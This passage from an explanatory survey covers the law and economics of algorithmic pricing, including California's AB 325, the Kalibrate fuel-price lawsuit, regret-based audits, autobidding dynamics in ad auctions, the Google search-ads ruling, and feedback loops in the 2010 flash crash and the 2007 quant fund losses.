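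Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that AB 325 may prohibit little that was previously legal, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion. The change to what a complaint must contain may matter more. Plaintiffs in California now need only make an agreement plausible. Under the Sherman Act, they must also point to evidence that tends to rule out independent action, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. The new California standard applies to every Cartwright Act case that depends on an agreement, whether or not it involves software.

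Smith's *AB 325 and SB 763* notes that other states and cities have focused on rental housing, and gives New York's bill A1417B as an example. The New York law, which took effect in December 2025, prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords. A landlord who follows such a recommendation can violate the law even without being coerced and even with the right to reject it.

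None of these rules applies to two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high, because the firms have not conspired, nobody has coerced them, and no common vendor has combined their data.

### The suit over fuel prices

The first test of AB 325 may be a lawsuit over gas prices in California. On 22 June 2026, drivers sued the software company Kalibrate and 14 gas station chains in federal court in California, according to The News International's *California lawsuit accuses gas stations of using AI to fix fuel prices* (2026). The drivers allege that stations give Kalibrate confidential data on costs and sales and let its software set their prices.

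One feature of Kalibrate's software, "restoration", allegedly helps nearly all stations in an area raise prices sharply at about the same time. It resembles the resetting that Musolff found on Amazon, but there one seller raised its price and hoped competitors would follow. If Kalibrate's records show that it arranged increases for several competitors at once, the drivers would have much better evidence of coordination.

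Some of the plaintiffs' other evidence is easier to explain without collusion. The complaint describes a station whose sales fell by 2.2 percent while its profit rose by $587 a week, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A new lawsuit says one penny added to every gallon*. A station that had been charging too little to maximize its profit would get the same result by raising its price on its own.

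The drivers put the overcharge at 6 to 30 cents a gallon. They also say that each extra cent costs Californians $134 million a year, but this figure covers all 13.4 billion gallons sold in the state. The named chains operate about 1,700 stations there, according to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit Accuses California Gas Stations Of Using AI to Raise Fuel Prices*. The total would apply only if stations outside the alleged scheme had also raised their prices.

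Kalibrate rejects the allegations, and Walmart, one of the defendants, said it would answer them in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says* (2026). No court had tested the claims when the article appeared on 1 July. The drivers may not benefit from California's lower standard for complaints, because federal courts generally apply their own standard, even to state-law claims.

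### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Commission similarly holds that a firm cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by pointing out that software chose the price. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm like an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction or control. But the guidelines do not make tacit collusion illegal, because European law also requires some form of agreement or coordination between firms.

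In 2016, the European Court of Justice ruled on a case in which firms could override a discount cap in their shared software. Lithuanian travel agencies used a booking system called Eturas, whose administrator announced a 3 percent cap on online discounts. An agency could still offer more, but only by taking extra technical steps. The court held that, despite this option, agencies that knew of the announcement could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

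The UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined the poster seller Trod in 2016 for agreeing with a competitor, GB eye, not to undercut each other on Amazon. The two firms used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The case was legally straightforward because people had made the agreement before the software applied it.

### Banning certain algorithms

The economist Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms outright, so that competition law would cover software that colludes without any agreement. Courts look for communication partly because they cannot observe a manager's strategy of rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. An authority can examine a program's strategy more easily, by reading the code or by feeding the program invented prices and recording how it responds.

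To decide which features of pricing programs to ban, researchers would run learning programs in simulated markets and look for features found only in the programs that reach high prices, and not in those that end up competing. They would then rerun the simulations without these features to check that prices fall and that the programs can still respond to changes in cost and demand.

Pricing rules that sustain high prices are hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. In the duopoly, a competitive firm responds to a price cut of 0.10 by cutting its own price by 0.025, while a firm using the rule that sustains a price of 0.9 cuts its price by about 0.078. A ban on matching more than half of a rival's price cut would distinguish the two. But if the products were identical, any competitor would have to match the whole cut or lose its customers. The authority would need a different limit for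 each market, and would have to know how customers respond to prices to set it.

A ban on punishment would also miss the pair of sellers that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, who kept prices high without threats. A program that keeps learning may change its behaviour after the authority has tested it.

### Auditing a seller's data

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing a seller's results instead of its code. The audit is based on regret, the measure used for no-regret learning. If a seller's regret is clearly above zero, its behaviour does not look like competitive learning.

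The auditor first collects the seller's prices, sales and costs, and the probability its program assigned to each price. For each price, the auditor then estimates how much the seller would have gained by replacing it with another price whenever the program chose it. Comparing prices one at a time accounts for sellers that charge more on days when they know demand is strong. The gains from the best replacements add up to what the researchers call calibrated regret. The seller passes if this total is close enough to zero.

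Suppose both firms in the duopoly normally charge 1, but firm 1's program charges 0.75 in about a tenth of the rounds, chosen at random. Over 1,000 rounds, firm 1 earns 0.50 per round in the roughly 900 rounds at the high price and 0.5625 per round in the roughly 100 at the low price. The auditor can infer that the low price would have earned 0.0625 more in each of the 900 rounds, or about 0.056 more per round averaged over all 1,000, so firm 1 fails the audit. Because the program chose the low price at random, the difference can't be explained by firm 1 saving that price for unusually good rounds.

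The method needs such experiments because if the program tried 0.75 only once in 1,000 rounds, the auditor would have a single observation and could conclude little from it. Sellers with fixed rules, such as those in the fly book case, would have to add some random prices before anyone could audit them this way. If a seller's usual price is already the best one, each random price costs the seller a little profit.

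Any such test must tolerate some regret, because estimates contain errors and even good programs need time to learn. The tolerance matters a great deal, as the duopoly shows:

| Price, firm 1 | Price, firm 2 | Firm 1's regret per round | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 1 |

In the second row, firm 2's fast software responds to firm 1's posted price. An auditor who tolerates regret of 0.01, about 2 percent of profit, would pass the firms in the first three rows, including two that earn 64 percent of the extra profit a cartel would make. A stricter test would need more data and would fail more of the honest sellers whose programs are still learning.

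A seller can also pass the audit by overstating its costs. If firm 1 claims a unit cost of 0.50, a price of 1 becomes its best reply to a rival that also charges 1, and its regret disappears. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge this problem in a 2025 refinement of the audit and suggest that authorities limit the costs a seller may claim to a reasonable range. That range could be wide for a hotel room or an apartment, since outsiders rarely know these costs.

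Auditing one seller may not be enough either. In a numerical example from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the learner would pass the audit even though prices were high. Only the other seller would fail. It earned about 0.37 a round, but could have earned about 0.97 by always pricing slightly below the learner's usual price of 0.98.

The audit would fail some firms that have not colluded. The two firms with faulty demand estimates would fail as soon as the auditor had data on lower prices, and a hotel whose manager is slow to update its rates might fail too. Failing shows that a seller passed up profit, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that alone should be illegal.

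## Automated bidding in advertising auctions

Software sets prices for sellers in the markets described so far, but in online advertising it bids for buyers. When someone opens a web page or types a search, an auction decides within a fraction of a second which advertiser gets the space. Each advertiser chooses only its own goal. The company that runs the auction writes the rules that determine, from everyone's bids, who wins and what they pay, and it may also supply the bidding software.

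### First-price and second-price auctions

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If the two highest bids are $5 and $3, the winner pays $5 in a first-price auction and $3 in a second-price auction.

A second-price auction makes bidding simple for an advertiser that wants to maximize profit. Suppose a space is worth $5 to the advertiser. Bidding $6 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $5 and $6, and then the advertiser pays more than the space is worth. Bidding $4 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $4 and $5, and then the advertiser loses a space it could have bought for less than $5. It should therefore bid exactly $5, whatever its rivals do, and economists call such an auction truthful. In a first-price auction, winning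 with a bid of $5 would leave no profit, so the advertiser has to bid less and guess how low it can go and still win.

Google switched its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru et al., 2024), a survey by Google researchers. There are far too many of these auctions for people to bid by hand. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* that the New York Times website alone could sell more than 25 million ad views a day, even with one ad per page.

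### Goals instead of bids

With autobidding, an advertiser sets a goal and one or more limits, and software calculates a bid for each auction. In the oldest products, the advertiser enters a daily budget and a list of keywords, and the software tries to get as many clicks as possible. In newer ones, the advertiser sets a target. With a target cost per acquisition, the software tries to get as many sales or sign-ups as it can while keeping their average cost at or below the target. A target return on ad spend works similarly but also accounts for the value of each sale.

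Formally, let v_j be the predicted value of winning auction j and p_j its price, and let x_j be 1 if the advertiser wins and 0 otherwise. The software tries to

maximize Σ v_j x_j, subject to Σ v_j x_j ≥ τ Σ p_j x_j,

where τ is the value the advertiser wants for each dollar it spends. A target of 0.5 sales per dollar is the same as a limit of $2 per sale.

This goal differs from profit because the limit applies to the average cost per sale. Suppose an advertiser sets a target of $20 per sale, and its software finds ten sales at $10 each. That leaves $100 to spare, so the software can buy ten more sales at $30 each, because 20 sales for $400 still average $20. If the advertiser earns $25 on each sale before advertising costs, it makes $150 on the first ten sales and loses $50 on the other ten.

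*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) suggests several reasons why advertisers state targets anyway. An advertiser can check its total spending and sales but cannot easily check whether software has maximized its profit. It can also compare the average return across websites, television and print. Firms often judge their marketing departments by such averages.

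*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) reports that most major advertising platforms have built-in autobidding. The 2024 survey describes adoption as strong but doesn't give the share of advertising bought this way. Some products leave advertisers few decisions beyond setting goals. In Google's Universal App Campaigns, for instance, advertisers only supplied goals such as a cost per installation and did not choose which searches or pages to target.

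### Two advertisers and two slots

Two bidding programs can both meet their targets and still waste much of the value an auction could create. Suppose advertiser 1 values slot A at 1 and slot B at 0.1, while advertiser 2 values only B, at 1. Each tells its software to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the slots it wins are worth to it.

If both programs bid these values in second-price auctions, advertiser 1 gets A free, because nobody else wants it, and advertiser 2 wins B for 0.1. The total value is 2, the most these slots can produce.

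But advertiser 1's software now has a value of 1 to spare. Autobidding programs commonly multiply all of an advertiser's values by the same number. With a multiplier of 12, advertiser 1 bids 1.2 for B and wins it at a price of 1. It has gained 1.1 in value and paid 1, so it is within its limit. Advertiser 2's software can't win B back because it would have to pay 1.2 for a slot worth 1. The total value falls to 1.1, although both programs have followed their instructions.

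The result is bad for advertiser 1 too if it cares about profit. It has paid 1 for a slot worth 0.1, and its value minus its payments has dropped from 1 to 0.1. The auction owner's revenue has risen from 0.1 to 1. Neither advertiser intended this, but the owner gains from it and may also have supplied the software.

### At least half of the value

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) proved in *Autobidding with Constraints* that in equilibrium, when every bidding program is doing its best against the others, advertisers together obtain at least half of the value that a central planner could create by assigning the ad slots.

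In a second-price auction, no value is lost on a slot if the planner's choice of advertiser wins it. If another advertiser wins, it must pay at least the bid made by the planner's choice, and that bid is at least what the slot is worth to the planner's choice. The total value lost is therefore no more than total spending, which is no more than the value the programs obtain, because each program meets its target. In the example, the value lost on B is 1, spending is 1 and the value obtained is 1.1, so the planner's total of 2 is less than twice 1.1.

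Mehta (2022) notes in *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* that the bound is tight even with two bidders. If advertiser 1 valued B at only 0.01, it could still win B for 1, and the total value would be 1.01, just over half of 2.

The bound does not restrict how the value is divided among advertisers, and in the example Advertiser 2 gets none. The bound also uses a measure of value that economists call liquid welfare. It is based on the advertisers' own targets, so a sale counts for more if its advertiser is willing to pay more for it. Liquid welfare leaves out what website users think of the ads.

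The 2019 result also takes the advertisers' instructions as given. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) lets advertisers choose their instructions strategically. If they can set a budget, they still obtain at least half of the best possible value in any equilibrium where they don't randomize. If they can state only a value per click or a target return, the best possible value can exceed what they obtain by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of advertisers. The settings offered to advertisers can therefore affect the whole market.

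### Bids that keep moving

Programs may never reach an equilibrium. Even calculating one is hard, according to *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints*, in the sense that no known method does it quickly in every market. In practice, each program adjusts its bids in response to its own results. Paes Leme and colleagues model this with a simple rule,

dm_i/dt = U_i,

where m_i is advertiser i's multiplier and U_i is the value it gains minus what it pays. A program with value to spare raises all its bids, and one that is paying too much lowers them.

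In the two-slot example, this rule turns the efficient outcome into the wasteful one. Suppose both multipliers start at 1. Advertiser 1 gets A free, so its software keeps raising its bids. When its bid for B passes 1, advertiser 2 still wins B but pays more than B is worth to it, so advertiser 2's software starts to cut its bid. Advertiser 1 eventually wins B at a price of about 1.81, which is more than it can afford. Advertiser 1 then wins B almost every time as the price drifts down towards 1.10, where it spends exactly as much as it gains.

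Paes Leme and colleagues proved that bids always settle when only two advertisers compete, if each slot is a tiny part of the market and bids don't grow without limit. But where they settle can depend on tiny differences in where they start. In one of their examples, advertiser 1 values two slots at 2 and 1, and advertiser 2 values them at 1 and 2. If both multipliers start equal, each advertiser wins its preferred slot and the total value is 4. If one advertiser's multiplier starts slightly higher, that advertiser ends up winning both slots and the total value is 3.

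With three advertisers, bids may never settle. Suppose each advertiser has a favourite slot, worth 2 to it, and a second choice, worth 1, as follows:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Advertiser 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Advertiser 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If advertiser 1's software raises its bids, advertiser 2 has to pay more for slot 2. Advertiser 2's software then cuts its bids, which makes slot 3 cheaper for advertiser 3. Advertiser 3's software then bids more, which makes slot 1 more expensive, so advertiser 1's software has to cut its bids. The cycle then repeats in the opposite direction. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated this market with values that varied randomly around a similar pattern, and the bids approached the same cycle from different starting points.

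A ring of four advertisers behaves differently because an increase in one advertiser's bid works its way around the ring and leads that advertiser to raise its bid again. The bids settle at levels that alternate between high and low around the ring. When Paes Leme and colleagues linked nine advertisers in three groups of three, the bids cycled at several frequencies at once and never exactly repeated. Such movements are still fairly predictable.

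*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that these auctions can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until long-term prediction becomes impossible. The researchers showed how to design a market in which programs using the same rule imitate an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. In their simulation, a small difference between two starting points doubled about every five units of the model's time. They proved that the market can imitate the circuit as closely as desired, but their evidence that the imitation remains chaotic is numerical.

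They also proved that chaos can occur with only two advertisers and two slots when programs adjust their bids in separate steps. This chaos requires large steps, so a programmer could prevent it by making the steps smaller. Imitating the circuit doesn't depend on large steps, but it needs an elaborate arrangement of slots and minimum prices that nobody is likely to create by accident.

These models also leave out much of what happens in real auctions. They keep each advertiser's values and target fixed and assume that the software predicts values perfectly. In practice, the number of people searching changes from hour to hour, so an advertiser could easily mistake a cycle caused by competing programs for a change in demand.

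Each advertiser can meet its target even when bids keep moving. Under the simple rule, an advertiser's average overpayment is at most its highest multiplier divided by the time elapsed. If the multiplier never exceeds 5, for example, the average overpayment after 1,000 units of time is at most 0.005. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite proofs that, under closely related rules, advertisers get at least half of the best possible value even if bids never settle. An advertiser may therefore know that it will meet its target even though nobody can predict which slots it will win next month.

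### The same advertisers under different rules

The owner of an auction can change these results by choosing another format. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that when bidding programs multiply all of an advertiser's values by one number, their bids in a first-price auction always settle at the advertisers' true values. In the two-slot example, advertiser 1 would then pay 1 for A and advertiser 2 would pay 1 for B. The total value would be 2, and all of it would go to the auction's owner.

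But a single multiplier is not necessarily the best strategy in a first-price auction. Advertiser 1 has no rival for A, so its software could bid 0.01 for A and 1.01 for B. The advertiser would win both for 1.02, less than the 1.1 they are worth to it, and the waste would return. Software that varies its multiplier could therefore undo the advantage of the first-price format.

A minimum price can also help. If advertiser 1 has to pay 1 for A, it has nothing left to spend on B.

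| Rule and bids | Winner of B | Total value | Owner's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, both bid their values | Advertiser 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Second-price, advertiser 1 multiplies its values by 12 | Advertiser 1 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Second-price, minimum price of 1 for A | Advertiser 2 | 2 | at least 1.10 |
| First-price, both bid their values | Advertiser 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| First-price, advertiser 1 bids 0.01 for A and 1.01 for B | Advertiser 1 | 1.1 | 1.02 |

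The advertisers place the same value on the slots in every row, but the owner's revenue ranges from 0.10 to 2. The owner decides which results are possible, but it can't pick every result because some depend on how the software bids.

Researchers have also looked for auction rules that guarantee more than half of the best possible value. Mehta proposes a randomized second-price auction for two bidders. The higher bidder is certain to win only if it bids at least 1.7 times the other's bid. Otherwise it wins with 60 percent probability. This raises the guarantee only from 50 to about 53 percent, and Mehta proves that no auction of this general kind can keep that advantage as the number of bidders grows.

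An owner who knows how much each advertiser values a slot can raise the guarantee to two-thirds by adding that value to the advertiser's bid, according to a proof Mehta cites. In a single round of the two-slot example, this would lift advertiser 2's bid for B from 1 to 2. Advertiser 1 would then have to pay 1.9 to win B, far more than its target allows. A platform may already have estimates of these values if it supplies the bidding software, but may not if a separate company does.

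### Learning bidders and low bids

Bidding software can also reduce the owner's revenue. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two bidders that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing simulations. Both valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If each bidder considers only the current round, both should bid 0.95 in either format.

The programs kept no record of past auctions, so they could not learn to punish each other. Each of 1,000 runs lasted a million auctions. The programs ended up bidding 0.95 in second-price auctions but much less in first-price auctions, where the average revenue was only 0.24. Each bidder therefore earned about 0.38 per first-price auction, compared with 0.025 per second-price auction.

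Banchio and Skrzypacz explain this partly by a cycle like the one Banchio and Mantegazza describe, in which two programs' estimates rise and fall together. Suppose both programs bid 0.20 in first-price auctions, so each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. If one tries 0.25 and the other eventually follows, each earns only 0.375, and both tend to return to 0.20.

In a first-price auction, the winner also earns more by lowering its bid until it is just above its rival's. This pushes bids down whenever the two programs' bids differ. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding less.

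Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. Programs that started with low bids in second-price auctions did not keep bidding low if they experimented enough. Allowing only small bid changes made little difference in either format. But when the researchers added an artificial push towards lower bids, the programs also settled on low bids in second-price auctions, which supports the researchers' explanation.

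They describe the low bids as tacit collusion. The bids look more like what Calvano and colleagues call spurious collusion, since either program could earn more in the next auction by raising its bid slightly, but the seller loses the same amount either way.

The auction's owner can prevent this loss by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. After a tie at 0.25, for example, a program lowers its estimate for a bid of 0.20, because that bid would have lost. As in the pricing simulations, programs that learned from choices they had not made became much more competitive, and first-price bids came close to the competitive level. Google began providing this information to bidders when it switched its ad exchange to first-price auctions.

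The result may not apply to the software that most advertisers use. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) argues that the result depends entirely on Q-learning, whereas the main advertising platforms use programs that spread a budget over many auctions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) likewise links the result to specific Q-learning programs used by both bidders. First-price bids rose to the advertisers' full values with the target-seeking programs that Paes Leme and colleagues studied. A platform therefore can't tell which format will bring in more money without knowing how the bidders' software works.

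### Google's text-ad prices

In its case against Google over online search, the US Justice Department argued that the company raised prices by using adjustable settings in its auctions, called "knobs" and "tunings". According to the department's trial slides, Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, agreed in his testimony that a monopolist could influence an auction's result by changing its algorithm: "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer."

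Varian's answer was about what a monopolist could do, which doesn't establish what Google did. On 5 August 2024, the federal court in Washington, D.C., found that Google had profitably raised prices for search text ads substantially above the competitive level, according to passages quoted in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. These supracompetitive prices were of a different kind from those in the simulations, because the bidding programs competed with one another while the company that ran the auction had the power to raise what advertisers paid.

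A change to the auction rules can raise average prices across millions of auctions while bids still determine individual prices, so Google did not have to choose what each advertiser paid per click. Google could also see the bids and payments before and after a change, whereas an advertiser saw only its own results. On the court's findings, Google could therefore control high prices in a way that no advertiser could.

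The court found that Google's text ads had become worse in two respects, which weakens the case that higher prices reflected more useful ads. Advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and they could no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google decides which searches are close enough to the advertiser's keywords. Both changes made it harder for advertisers to check or correct what Google bought for them.

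An advertiser with a target may also not notice a price increase. In the earlier example, the software bought ten sales at $10 and ten at $30 to meet its target average of $20. If the cheaper sales rise to $15 each, the software can buy only five of the $30 sales without exceeding the target. The advertiser gets 15 sales for $300 instead of 20 for $400. Because the reported average cost is still $20, the advertiser may blame the missing sales on weak demand.

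The same example shows a limit to the platform's power. Its revenue from this advertiser falls by a quarter, because the software will not exceed the target. The platform gains from raising the price only if other advertisers pay enough for the space this one no longer buys, or if this advertiser responds to the drop in sales by accepting a higher cost per sale.

The court held that Google had unlawfully monopolized the markets for general search and search text ads through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024). The high ad prices were evidence that Google had used its monopoly power, but the court did not hold Google liable for changing its auction settings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its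 opinion on remedies, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), on 2 September 2025. Since liability rested on the contracts, a remedy aimed at them would affect ad prices only indirectly, by making it easier for other search engines to compete for users and advertisers.

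## Feedback loops in automated trading

Trading programs, like bidding programs in advertising auctions, react to prices and trades that other programs have partly caused. If their reactions make the other programs react in turn, the result is a feedback loop. The booksellers' loop took weeks to push up the price of the fly book. In what became known as the flash crash, on 6 May 2010, a loop in US financial markets was over in minutes.

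### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Share prices had been falling since the morning on news of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts for about $4.1 billion, to limit its losses on the shares it owned if prices fell further. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The report did not name the company, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

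The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule normally keeps a large order from swamping the market, because the program sells slowly when trading is slow.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and rarely hold large positions for long, were among the first buyers. Investors who wanted to own the contracts also bought, as did arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs sold the corresponding shares as they bought E-minis, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began to resell, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly before the price hit its low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

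At 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. A few prices rose instead. James Angel, a finance professor, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that one trade in the auction house Sotheby's appeared at $100,000 a share.

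### How selling a share of volume feeds itself

A program set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands. If high-frequency traders then resell contracts among themselves and volume doubles to 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no additional investor wants to own any. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary on the regulators' report, identifies this loop as the core of the crash.

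How far the loop goes depends on how often traders resell each contract. Suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sells S contracts a minute, total volume is 10,000 + kS. Its sales therefore settle where

S = 0.09 × (10,000 + kS), or S = 900 / (1 − 0.09k).

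| Times each contract changes hands | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 3 | 1,233 |
| 6 | 1,957 |
| 9 | 4,737 |
| 12 | grows without limit |

The loop grows with each round, as the booksellers' prices did, if 0.09 × k is above 1, which happens when each contract changes hands more than about 11 times. In a real market, the growth would stop when the program had sold everything or buyers disappeared.

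Figures in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, show how much the effect of the same instruction could vary. Over the three days before 6 May, traders exchanged an average of about 2.4 million E-minis in each 405-minute main session, or 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken 2 hours and 20 minutes to sell all 75,000. On 6 May it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. Resale explains only part of the difference, because trading was unusually heavy that day.

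Whoever set the program's share of trading at 9 percent did not control how fast it sold, which depended partly on how other programs reacted to its sales. A minimum price would have stopped the program as the market fell.

### Disputes over the cause

CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, denied that trading in the contract had caused the crash. In a response quoted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), it described the sales as genuine hedging. They made up 1.3 percent of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9 percent of volume during the period in question.

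The number of contracts traders are willing to hold is a better measure of how much selling a market can absorb than volume, which counts the same contract again whenever someone resells it. Kirilenko and colleagues examined more than 15,000 accounts and classified 16 of the most active as high-frequency traders. Together these never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and smaller market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, never held more than 1,500. The program sold several times as many before the pause.

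But the program can't be the whole explanation either, because the same instruction did much less damage after the pause. By then buyers had returned, and prices were recovering while the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts.

The role of the high-frequency traders is less clear. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between prices and these traders' purchases was the same during the crash as on the three previous days, whereas the other market makers' behaviour changed. In his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle concludes that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash. He also thinks that their rapid resale of contracts, which he calls the hot potato effect, made the 9 percent program sell faster and probably increased its effect on the price.

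Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell steeply. An earlier version of the study by Kyle and his co-authors said that high-frequency trading appeared to have made the fall worse. The published version says only that the sales coincided with large price declines, since prices and traders' holdings influence each other. If high-frequency traders did make the fall worse, they did so by following their usual trading pattern.

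Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the hot potato account. The market data firm Nanex argued that Waddell & Reed's program never sent orders that would execute immediately. If so, the program waited for buyers to accept its prices and put less direct pressure on the market. But a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best price available.

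Nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, according to Encyclopedia.pub. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one plans to cancel before anyone can accept them. Large fake sell orders can lead other traders, or their programs, to act as if the price is about to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, which established that he deceived the market but left open how much of the crash he caused.

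If his orders did contribute, some of the signals that drove the loop were deliberate, although nobody appears to have planned the crash itself. Waddell & Reed said it had not intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

### Separate funds with the same shares

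A loop can also form among traders who don't watch one another's orders, if they own the same assets and have borrowed to buy them. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules suffered unprecedented losses. They bought shares they expected to do well and sold borrowed shares they expected to do badly, which is called selling short. The amounts on each side were similar, so a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on the funds.

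Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds of this kind had to close their positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. The sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and the purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares they had sold short. The similar funds lost money on both sides.

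Because the funds had borrowed, those losses led to more sales. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own capital, owns $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. If the shares it owns fall by 2 percent and those it has sold short rise by 2 percent, the fund loses $16 million. Its capital is now $84 million, while its positions still total $800 million. To return to its original ratio of eight times capital, it must cut its positions to $672 million, or by 16 percent. Those trades move prices further against every fund with similar positions, and those funds must then cut their own positions to restore their ratios.

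Selling is sensible for each fund, and its lender may force it to sell. The funds would do better if they all waited, but none can see the others' positions or safely wait alone. A manager who reviewed every trade personally would face the same pressure. The 2007 loop therefore depended more on borrowing and similar strategies than on the speed of the software.

Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data to examine the timing in a follow-up study. Their simulations point to a small wave of forced trading on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market makers also temporarily withdrew some of the capital they used to absorb other traders' orders. The strategies rebounded sharply on 10 August, which suggests that the forced trades, rather than news about the companies, had moved prices.

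However, Khandani and Lo inferred all this from hedge fund returns, share prices and simulated strategies. They did not have the funds' trading records, and they call their account a hypothesis.

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update made the trading firm Knight Capital's system send millions of unintended orders, which cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The error would have been expensive however other programs reacted, and Knight could have prevented it by testing the update properly.

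### Pausing the market

During the flash crash, Waddell & Reed could have stopped its own program, but it could not make other traders buy. Traders who withdrew to avoid losses reduced the number of buyers for everyone else. Only the exchanges could halt all trading at once, which they do with circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move too far.

The five-second pause in the E-mini came from a circuit breaker designed for stop orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next stop order, so stop orders can create their own feedback loop. CME's system halts trading if it calculates that such a series of orders would move the E-mini by more than a set limit, which in 2010 was 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. During the halt, traders can submit, change and cancel orders. Trading restarts with an auction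 that matches the accumulated orders at a single price.

The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause helped. Five seconds is a long time for trading programs, and the auction let buyers who had arrived separately trade together. But buyers might have returned around then anyway, and one success is weak evidence of how a pause would work in another crash.

The pause also covered only the E-mini, while shares kept trading. Within weeks, the SEC chairman told Congress that the agency was working with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual stocks. The exchanges introduced them that June.

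On 24 August 2015, a wave of selling triggered nearly 1,300 of these pauses in fewer than 500 securities. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They couldn't do this safely when trading in the fund and its holdings stopped and restarted at different times. As a result, although each pause followed its rule, the pauses contributed to many funds trading far below the value of their holdings.

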